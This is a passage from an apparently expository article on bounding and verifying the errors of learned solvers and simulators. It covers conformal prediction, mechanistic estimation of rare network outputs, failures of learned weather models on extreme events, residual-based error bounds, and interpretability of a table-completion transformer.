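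With such a generator, there is little reason to derive an error bound from the training data, because 3,000 fresh tests without an error give a bound of 0.1%. In the PAC-Bayes example, reducing the penalty from 20 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 2.5 billion training instances. Even a sharper form of the inequality, which applies to networks that make no training errors, would require about five million.

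About 5% of the 7-by-7 tables have a row or column with too few visible entries to determine the rest. If a tester counts every noticeably wrong entry as a failure, even the best possible solver will fail on many of those tables, so a run with no failures may be impossible. The tester could leave those tables out, but the resulting limit on the failure rate would cover only the tables that remain.

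Because tests are quick to run, the weakest assumption behind an error bound for a learned solver is usually that the test distribution matches the inputs the solver will get in use. Testing on a billion random 3-SAT formulas can give an extremely tight bound for random 3-SAT formulas, but it gives no bound for formulas from circuit design, which the random generator practically never produces.

We can state what it takes to carry a bound over from $D$ to the distribution $D'$ of a user's own instances. Suppose no instance is more than $w$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. Then the user's error rate is

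$$\sum_{x \text{ fails}} D'(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x \text{ fails}} D(x) \;=\; wp.$$

With $p$ at most 0.1% and $w = 50$, the user's error rate is at most 5%. The solver that always fails on a peculiar type making up 0.01% of $D$ may well pass 3,000 random tests, because a test set of that size contains no instance of this type about 74% of the time. The limit of 0.1% is still true. But for a user who works only with that type, $w$ is at least 10,000, and the inequality gives a useless limit of at least 1,000%. In practice, users can rarely calculate $w$, because nobody has written down the distribution of the problems they will meet.

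Testers can reduce the problem by running separate tests for each kind of instance. If a model makes no errors in 3,000 tests of each of 20 kinds, they can be 95% confident that all 20 error rates are below 0.2%. This bound holds for any mixture of the 20 kinds. But testers have to identify the kinds in advance and need enough instances of each. Testers of weather models can't generate more real weather, and the record contains few of the extremes that people most want to test.

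### Conformal prediction

An error rate treats each answer as right or wrong. The output of a learned simulator is nearly always slightly wrong, so an engineer may prefer a margin of error around it. Conformal prediction supplies one for any model. Take a network that predicts the temperature at the middle of a heated rod, and suppose the engineer wants the margin to contain the true temperature at least 90% of the time. The method then works as follows:

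1. Train the network and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Collect a calibration set of instances that played no part in the training, say 99 rods, and compute their true temperatures with a trusted solver.
3. Run the network on each rod and record a score, here the absolute error.
4. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
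5. If that score is 0.4 degrees, report every new prediction as "plus or minus 0.4 degrees".

To prove this, we rank the new rod's unknown score together with the 99 calibration scores. If the order of the 100 rods carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true temperature lies within the margin. (Ties can only raise this probability.) In general, the coverage is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

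This condition on the order, called exchangeability, requires every ordering of the calibration instances and the new one to be equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Nobody has to know how the network works, and it doesn't have to be accurate, though an inaccurate network gets a wide margin. If $k$ is greater than $n$, the method returns an infinite margin, so a finite margin that misses at most once in a billion requires nearly a billion calibration instances.

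The guarantee covers the average over all inputs, which is much weaker than coverage for each kind of input. Suppose 90% of the rods are made of one metal, and the network is always within 0.4 degrees for these. The other 10% have a joint between two metals, and the network is always off by more. A margin of 0.4 degrees then has the promised 90% coverage, but for an engineer who works only with jointed rods, it never contains the true temperature. A separate calibration set for jointed rods would fix this, but only if someone has noticed that they are different.

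Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, applied the method to Fourier neural operators, which predict a whole field instead of one temperature. They trained one network to predict the solution and another to estimate the size of its error at each grid point. The margin at a point is the estimated error multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, which is the same everywhere. For each calibration instance, the score is the smallest $\lambda$ for which the margins contain the true solution at 90% of the grid points. Conformal calibration then sets $\lambda$ for new instances to one of these scores. With probability at least 90%, the resulting margins for a new instance contain the true solution on at least 90% of the grid.

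They tested this on flow through a porous material, with 500 instances for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the random split 3,000 times. On a 60-by-60 grid, coverage varied around 90% almost exactly as the theory predicts. Coverage with an earlier method was about 98% because its margins were wider than necessary. Depending on the grid, its factors were 1.16 to 2.37 times as large as the new method's. The new method also reached its target on a harder problem with a swirling fluid, where the network's relative error was about 13%.

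Coverage varies between splits because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. With 500 calibration instances and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 1.3 percentage points. A user who calibrates only once may therefore have a true coverage of 88% without knowing it.

Changing the grid reduced coverage far more. Developers often present neural operators as models that can run on a finer grid than the one they trained on. When Stent and Boullé calibrated on a coarser grid and then ran both networks directly on the finest one, coverage fell to zero for every coarse grid they tried. Instances on the new grid are not exchangeable with the calibration instances. Running the networks on the coarse grid and interpolating the results worked only when that grid was already fine, at 84 by 84 points. Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction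 in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, calculate a separate allowance for the effect of the grid and report that their method's coverage varies less when the resolution changes.

The two-level guarantee also allows the true solution to lie any distance outside the margins on a tenth of the grid. That may be harmless when estimating the average pressure in a reservoir, but not when looking for the point of highest pressure. Other conformal methods cover every grid point at once, but their margins must be wide enough for the worst point, which can make them uninformative.

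### Estimating rare failures from the weights

All these methods count failures in a sample, even if the count is zero, so they need more than $1/p$ instances to establish that an error rate is as low as $p$. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to avoid needing so many instances. ARC worries about AI systems that behave catastrophically in very unusual situations, and its *Competing with sampling* points out that random sampling is extremely slow at estimating the probability of such behavior. ARC's alternative is a mechanistic estimate, deduced from a network's weights without running the network on any sample inputs.

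*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops such estimates for a simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, then applies a function such as ReLU. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the network's inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

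The method passes a summary of the whole distribution of values through the network, one layer at a time, using numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution is from normal. For example, the third-order cumulant of a single neuron measures how lopsided its distribution is.

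Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ transforms the cumulants exactly. If the inputs have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the outputs have mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^T$. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with $k$ copies of $W$ at order $k$. The errors come from the activation function, because the cumulants after a ReLU depend on the full distribution before it, which a few low-order cumulants don't determine.

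A network with two inputs is enough to see this. Let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2), \qquad y = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2).$$

Before the first ReLU, both neurons are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. After the ReLU, each has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and variance 0.341, so the sum $h_1 + h_2$ has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. So far everything is exact. The sum is never negative, so the last ReLU leaves it unchanged and the correct final mean is 0.798. If we keep only the mean and variance and treat the sum as normal, it is negative about 17% of the time, and replacing the negative values with zero raises the estimated mean to 0.871. Including the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 0.833, which removes roughly half of the error.

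Wide random networks are easier than this example. Each neuron sums hundreds of terms with random weights, so its input is close to normal and a few low-order cumulants describe it well. Wu and colleagues keep all cumulants up to some order $K$ and show that the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once do not become small in wide networks, so Wu and colleagues had to treat them with extra care. When they left this out, the error stopped falling with width.

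For a network of width $n$, sampling reaches a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Each sample takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer, so the total grows like $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ multiplications, a reduction by a factor proportional to the width. At width 256, a complete table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries, and the reduction comes from storing such tables in factored form. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. Because it leaves out constant factors, it guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks.

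In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. The advantage shrank in deeper networks. It was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised the code.

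Wu and colleagues created rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared their mechanistic estimate with sampling on a budget of 5,695 samples. Once the probability falls below about one in 5,695, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The mechanistic estimate was typically within 30% of the true value even at probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000.

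A run of 5,695 tests without a failure would only show that the probability of failure is probably below one in 1,900. That limit is valid for any network, but the mechanistic estimate is accurate on average over networks with random weights. The theorems and the main experiments both concern these untrained networks. Training a solver can create high-order relationships between neurons that strongly affect its output, and the method would ignore them.

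ARC hopes to extend the method by updating the estimate during training, using "advice" about which of these relationships to track. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given a record of how training produced the weights. If they're right, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. ARC is still far from this goal. It can't yet match sampling on a trained network with only 432 parameters, described in its *AlgZoo*.

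An estimate of this kind also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure. For learned solvers, a generator of random tables or formulas already describes the inputs exactly, but nobody has such a description for film ratings.

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered \$100,000 in prizes for better methods, partly because the existing ones break down in deeper networks. The final phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The contest's networks also had random weights.

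## Errors in learned physics simulators

Testing a forecasting model against past weather gives a good estimate of its average error, but much weaker evidence about its error in record heat or the strongest storms, when forecasts matter most. Researchers have therefore looked for the conditions in which learned weather models fail. They can also check whether a forecast obeys certain physical laws, which doesn't require past observations because those laws hold in any weather.

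### How learned weather models are trained and scored

Most learned weather models share a basic design, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write as

$$x(t+\Delta t) = N(x(t)).$$

The network $N$ takes the state $x$ of the global atmosphere at time $t$ and predicts the state a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours. The state lists quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind at points on a grid, often about 28 kilometres apart. For a ten-day forecast with a six-hour step, a program runs the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The training data cover about 40 years and usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, usually the squared or absolute difference between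 the prediction and the reconstruction.

Forecasters score single forecasts mainly by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Since small differences in the starting state can lead to quite different weather, they also run ensembles of 50 or more forecasts to describe the range of possible outcomes. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the ensemble and $y$ is the observed value,

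$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

and lower is better. Suppose half of an ensemble predicts 30 degrees, the other half predicts 34, and the temperature turns out to be 34. The average error is 2 degrees and the average difference between two draws is also 2, so the score is 1. A single forecast of 32 degrees would score 2.

The best learned weather models now have better average scores than physics-based models. ECMWF's own figures for AIFS show this, as does *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble throughout 2022. For near-ground temperatures three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the CRPS by 25% relative to the physics ensemble, and WeatherGen reduced it by 17%. But a standard statistical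 correction, fitted to the physics ensemble's past errors, reduced it by 14%. Comparing the learned models with the uncorrected ensemble therefore overstates what they add.

Forecasting centres mostly run both learned and physics-based models. ECMWF operates AIFS beside its physics-based system, and *AICON* (2026) describes another operational learned model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using a learned model together with physics-based ones in 2025 (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. In November, ECMWF announced that it was bringing a model into real-time use that forecasts directly from observations, without a physics-based estimate of the starting state.

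### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, built a test from weather that broke local records. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every value in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave often breaks records in neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.

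One study compared three learned weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. Over the whole test year, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had lower wind errors. For record-breaking events, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their predictions were softly capped near the old record. HRES had much less bias. Repeating the test on 2018 data gave the same pattern.

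Choosing test days by their outcomes causes what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicts a record every day never misses one, and a score that covers only record days ignores all its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared how often each model's record forecasts were right when all the models caught the same share of records. HRES did better on this measure too.

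Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of forecast are meant to produce different things. Training on squared error pushes a network towards the average of all plausible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one outcome. Averaging can make a forecast better overall and worse on extremes without removing any information. Suppose daily temperatures are normally distributed around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a physics model's forecasts vary just as much and have a correlation of 0.9 with the real temperatures. Moving every forecast 10% of the way towards the seasonal average reduces the root mean square error from 2.24 to 2.18 degrees overall, but raises it from 2.6 to 3.5 degrees on days that turn out 15 degrees hotter than average.

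Anyone can undo this adjustment, so the adjusted forecasts are as informative as the originals. They are also too cool on hot days by an amount that grows in proportion to the heat, much like the networks' errors. That pattern alone doesn't prove that a network can't predict anything beyond its training data. However, the gap between HRES and the networks was widest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

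Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted misses and false alarms for records in 2022. These are the results for heat, one to ten days ahead:

| Model | Records missed (%) | Record forecasts that were false alarms (%) | Record forecasts per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9 | 49.8 | 0.60 |
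| Aurora | 73.2 | 29.4 | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6 | 49.8 | 0.37 |

Out of every 1,000 heat records, HRES caught about 531 and gave 990 false alarms, while Aurora caught 268 and gave 112. Switching from Aurora to HRES adds about 3.3 false alarms for each extra record caught. That is worthwhile for a city that can issue heat warnings cheaply, but not for an organiser who has to cancel an event each time. HRES ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the record days, but last at longer lead times when they used a score that penalises false alarms heavily. When they corrected for each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records. Aurora users could therefore catch more records by issuing a warning whenever its forecast comes close to the existing record.

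Ensembles make the comparison easier because they give probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For record heat three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved this score by 24% over the physics ensemble, and by more than the statistical correction did. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

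Whether a record occurred depends on the reference data. In 2022, ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 cases of record heat and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. I think this is the best evidence so far that a learned ensemble can beat a physics-based one on record heat, but it covers only one variable in one year and doesn't settle whether the same is true for wind or cold.

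### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Existing weather models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of their training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore trained 25 copies of one learned model, FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets. The first dataset contained all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. The second left out every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The third, a control, was the same size as the second but kept those storms. The fourth left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic.

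They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa. The copies trained on strong storms predicted the strengthening fairly well but slightly underestimated it. In forecasts from the copies trained without strong storms, the rapid fall in pressure ended near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely dropped below 980. When these copies started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecasts indicated the error.

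These copies still predicted ordinary global weather about as accurately as the others, so a developer who looked only at average scores would not have noticed the failure.

The copies trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there than those trained without any strong storms, so the network had learned something from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well. This complicates the tests on local records, because a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. The training data may contain many events similar to a local record, or none if the weather pattern behind it is new.

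A storm can also be unusual because of its path. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse than those models on the rare storms that turn sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Later models have narrowed the gap on strong storms. Alet and colleagues trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, because the usual grid is too coarse to show a storm's strongest winds. The model's average position error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics ensemble. Its wind-speed forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US physics model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*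 (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones and found that the operational learned ensembles had a larger advantage over the physics ensemble near cyclones than across the globe.

The physics-based models still help. The hurricane centre averages the forecasts of several other models. At long lead times, this average predicted wind speeds better than WeatherNext Cyclones did, and a weighted combination of the two, which Alet and colleagues tuned on storms from 2022, did better than either. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on many strong storms, so its success doesn't show how well it would predict a storm stronger than all of them.

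### How small errors grow

Tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones. The butterfly effect, in its strict sense, means that smaller disturbances grow faster in proportion to their size. Successive improvements in measuring the starting state therefore extend useful forecasts by less and less.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model, does not reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting state quickly grow into large differences in the forecast. Researchers test for this by starting many forecasts from almost identical states and measuring how far apart the winds drift. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in their own networks. In the physics models, the spread from the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while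 in the networks it grew at a slower, steady rate that didn't depend on the size of the disturbance. Both kinds of model behaved similarly for large disturbances. In 2026 Selz and Craig found the same gap in other designs, including GenCast and Aurora. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four recent models and concluded that learned models need better physical constraints.

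But constraints may make forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the 24-hour network's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The one-hour network came much closer to reproducing the effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers also tested networks on a simplified system of 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, with long time steps, predicted them about seven times as accurately as networks trained on all the variables.

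One proposed explanation is that coarse training data let a network learn the average influence of small-scale motion without reproducing the rapid error growth that comes with it. A network can thus be more accurate partly because it is less realistic, and a test of realism could reject the better model. The missing error growth still matters when someone checks a forecast by slightly changing the starting state, because a learned model will make the atmosphere look more stable than it is.

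Other tests have found realistic physics in the same network. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather with four classical experiments that don't resemble its training data. One experiment added a steady source of heat in the tropics to otherwise average conditions. The network produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts near such a source, and large waves that travelled towards higher latitudes. A program that only replayed past weather would be unlikely to do this. But the experiments don't bound the error of any particular forecast, and the network evidently didn't respond realistically to very small disturbances.

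### Conservation of mass and energy

Some physical laws let a user check a forecast without knowing the correct answer. For example, a uniform insulated rod keeps the same average temperature because it can't gain or lose heat. Suppose the temperatures at four equally spaced points start at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and a network predicts 19, 23, 29 and 33 some time later. The starting values add up to 100 and the predicted ones to 104. We don't know the correct later temperatures, but they must also add up to 100, so the four errors add up to 4. The average size of the error is therefore at least 1 degree.

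A forecast can have the right total and still be badly wrong. If it predicts 40, 30, 20 and 10, for example, heat would have had to keep flowing from colder parts of the rod to hotter ones after the temperatures had evened out. The total is also easy to correct by subtracting 1 degree from each of the network's predictions, but this does not fix errors in how the heat is spread along the rod.

Energy conservation is harder to check for the atmosphere, which constantly gains energy from sunlight and loses it to space. The change in total energy has to equal the energy that came in minus the energy that went out, and a user can't calculate that difference if the model doesn't output those flows. Mass is easier to check because surface pressure measures the weight of the air above, so its global average, minus the share due to water vapour, should stay almost constant. The learned models that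 Zhang and colleagues tested do not explicitly enforce an energy balance or any other physical constraint, so their forecasts could fail these checks.

Sun and colleagues ran a related check on their cyclone forecasts. Above the layer of air near the ground, the pull towards a cyclone's low-pressure centre roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

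Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the wind speed around it, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ accounts for the Earth's rotation. If a forecast has a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, and $f = 0.00005$ per second, the pressure surface must rise outward by about 5.4 metres per kilometre to balance the wind. If the forecast slope were only 3 metres per kilometre, which balances a wind of about 37 metres per second, the forecast's wind and pressure would not be in balance.

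The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance at all distances from the centre. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the copies trained on strong storms did no better than the others, within the uncertainty of the test. The check therefore found real errors but couldn't distinguish the copies that predicted a storm's strength fairly well from those that missed it.

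### Bounds from the equation residual

When we know the equations, we can substitute a network's answer into them and see how much is left over. For some problems this gives a strict bound on the error. Suppose the exact solution $x$ satisfies a linear system $Ax = b$, and a network returns $\hat x$. The residual is $r = b - A\hat x$, which takes one matrix-vector multiplication to compute. Because $b = Ax$, we have $r = A(x - \hat x)$, so the error is $x - \hat x = A^{-1}r$. Write $\|v\|$ for the length of a vector and $\|A\|$ for the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen one. Then

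$$\|x-\hat x\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|b\| = \|Ax\| \le \|A\|\,\|x\|.$$

Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|\;\frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}.$$

The factor $\|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$ is the condition number of $A$. With a condition number of 1,000 and a relative residual of one in a million, the relative error is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. This bound holds for the particular answer being checked, regardless of the network that produced it or the data used to train that network.

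The relative error in a solution is at most the condition number of the equations times the relative residual. For the steady temperatures of a heated rod, with its ends held at fixed temperatures and its length divided into 50 intervals, the condition number is about 1,000, so a relative residual of one in a million guarantees an error below about 0.1%. With 500 intervals, the condition number is about 100,000, and the same residual guarantees only an error below about 10%. The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. If a network's relative residual is 1% on the 50-interval rod, the bound is about 1,000%, even though the answer may be quite good. The bound covers only the error in solving the equations on the grid, and their exact solution may differ from the temperatures in a real rod.

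For a simulation over time, errors can build up from step to step. Let $F$ be the exact rule that advances the state by one step. Suppose each step of the network's forecast differs from what $F$ would give by at most $\delta$, and $F$ multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. If the starting state is exact, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

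For heat in a rod, differences even out, so $L$ is no more than 1 and the bound is at most $n\delta$. With $\delta$ equal to one in a million, the error after a thousand steps is at most 0.001. In a chaotic system such as the weather, $L$ is greater than 1. If each step covers one day and differences can double in that time, the bound is $1{,}023\,\delta$ after ten days and more than a billion times $\delta$ after 30. The bound soon exceeds the difference between any two possible states of the weather, so it no longer limits how wrong the forecast could be.

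A long-range forecast can satisfy the equations exactly and still predict the wrong weather, and no better proof can change that. Suppose two exact solutions start from states that differ by one part in a million. If the difference doubles each day, the solutions have almost nothing in common after 20 days, yet both have a residual of zero. The butterfly effect makes this worse because the smallest differences grow fastest, so a growth rate $L$ that holds for large errors is too low for small ones.

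Even a one-step residual is hard to obtain for a learned weather model. The equations describe how the air changes from moment to moment, but each step of the network covers hours and omits small-scale motion. To compute $F$, a user would have to run a physics model from the network's state for the length of the step, and the check was supposed to avoid the need for such a reference forecast.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

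A network can also predict a physical system accurately without using the law that governs it. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that predicted the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems well. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance, but the forces the network predicted did not follow this law.

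A single planet around a star returns to the same place after every orbit, so a program can predict its position perfectly by copying the position from one orbit earlier, without using masses or forces.

Vafa and colleagues use a method they call an inductive bias probe, in which they repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets that agree with a proposed theory, then examine how the resulting versions extrapolate to other inputs. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends on its current position and velocity and on the masses, so two different histories that lead to the same current state should be equivalent. If the network had organised its knowledge around this current state, it should have needed only a few examples of a new task to treat such histories alike.

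The result is good evidence that the network couldn't readily apply Newton's law to a new question. It doesn't prove that the law was absent from the original network, because the extra training changed the weights and may not have used what was already there. The probe also tests one theory at a time, and a network might instead rely on the geometry of ellipses, which describes the motion of a single planet exactly. A poor result on forces also doesn't make the orbit predictions less accurate on systems like those in the training data.

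The distinction matters when conditions change. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, according to Newton's law, but a program that copied the previous orbit would predict that the planet keeps circling. Hakim and Masanam's added heat source was this more demanding kind of test, and Pangu-Weather passed it. But an experiment on a network's answers can rule out only some of the methods it might be using, because several methods may give the same answers in every case anyone has tried.

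## Recovering the algorithm from the weights

Experiments like the one on planetary orbits leave several methods that a network might be using, so researchers also study its weights and intermediate values. They hope to write down a procedure that a person can follow and then show that the network carries it out. If they succeed, anyone can try to prove things about that procedure, as we do for mergesort.

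### A network that completes tables

The 7-by-7 matrix-completion network is a good place to try this because it is small and has a lower error than the textbook method. Gopalani and colleagues used a four-layer BERT, a transformer designed to fill in missing words. The network receives each number, rounded to two decimals, as if it were a word, and a special symbol stands for a hidden entry. Training ran for 50,000 steps, with 256 new tables at each step. The error barely changed until about step 15,000, then dropped sharply as the network went from predicting roughly 0 for every hidden entry to filling them in fairly accurately.

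The network's outputs alone are enough to rule out nuclear-norm minimisation, the textbook method, and its close variants as the algorithm it learned. Gopalani and colleagues ran the textbook method on the same kind of tables and found that the network's completions had a lower error but a larger nuclear norm. A procedure that minimises the nuclear norm would not return the larger one. They also tried versions of the method that allow small errors in the visible entries in exchange for a smaller nuclear norm. The best of these had a mean squared error of 0.040 on the hidden entries, about three times the network's.

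The network's advantage also seems to depend on the tables it trained on. When Gopalani and colleagues changed the rank or the number of rows, the network's error was close to that of nuclear-norm minimisation.

Gopalani and colleagues also looked at the attention heads. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in its input, here one for each of the 49 entries. For each position, a head computes 49 weights that add up to 1, uses them to average information from all the positions, and adds the result to that position's vector. The network has eight heads in each of its four layers, and many of their weights form clear patterns. Some heads collect information from the same row as the entry being filled in, and others from the same column. The researchers then fixed which entries were hidden, so that some rows had only one visible entry, and found more specific roles.

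To measure how much each group of heads matters, they replaced its weights with equal ones, so that every position received the plain average of all the others. This is how the mean squared error on hidden entries changed:

| Where the heads put most of their weight | Heads | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible entries only, ignoring hidden ones | 9 | 0.014 | 0.189 |
| Mostly the middle row, whatever the input (first layer) | 6 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
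| The column with the longest unbroken run of visible entries | 3 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| The entry itself | 2 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| The only visible entry in a mostly hidden row | 3 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

Setting equal weights in all 32 heads raised the error to 0.218, about its level before the sudden drop. Another experiment showed that the heads carry the information that determines the answer. Gopalani and colleagues gave the network a table with every sign reversed, but replaced the heads' outputs with those from the original table. The network then returned the original values at the hidden positions, with their original signs.

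We still don't know what the network does with the information the heads collect. If one entry of a rank-1 table is hidden, we can fill it in by multiplying a visible entry in its row by one in its column and dividing by the entry where the other row and column meet. We could also start with guesses for the row and column factors and improve them in turn until their products match the visible entries. Both methods collect information along rows and columns, so row heads and column heads are compatible with either. For rank 2 there are more possibilities.

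Gopalani and colleagues looked for intermediate results that might narrow this down. They used linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors. In a deeper version of the network, probes could recover the visible part of an entry's row from layers 3 and 4, and they predicted the hidden values increasingly well from later layers. But the probes could not recover the table's singular vectors, the directions that go with its singular values. Their predictions pointed in the right direction hardly more often than random ones. The network might not compute these vectors, or it might store them in a form that a linear formula can't read.

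A programmer with only this description could not write code that completes a table. The description also doesn't explain why the network is more accurate than nuclear-norm minimisation, or let us predict which tables the network will get wrong. Gopalani and colleagues leave a mathematical statement of the algorithm for future work.

### An update rule with four lines

A more restricted network on a related problem did yield such a statement. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained transformers on 20-by-20 matrices of rank 10, always with the same 2-by-2 corner hidden:

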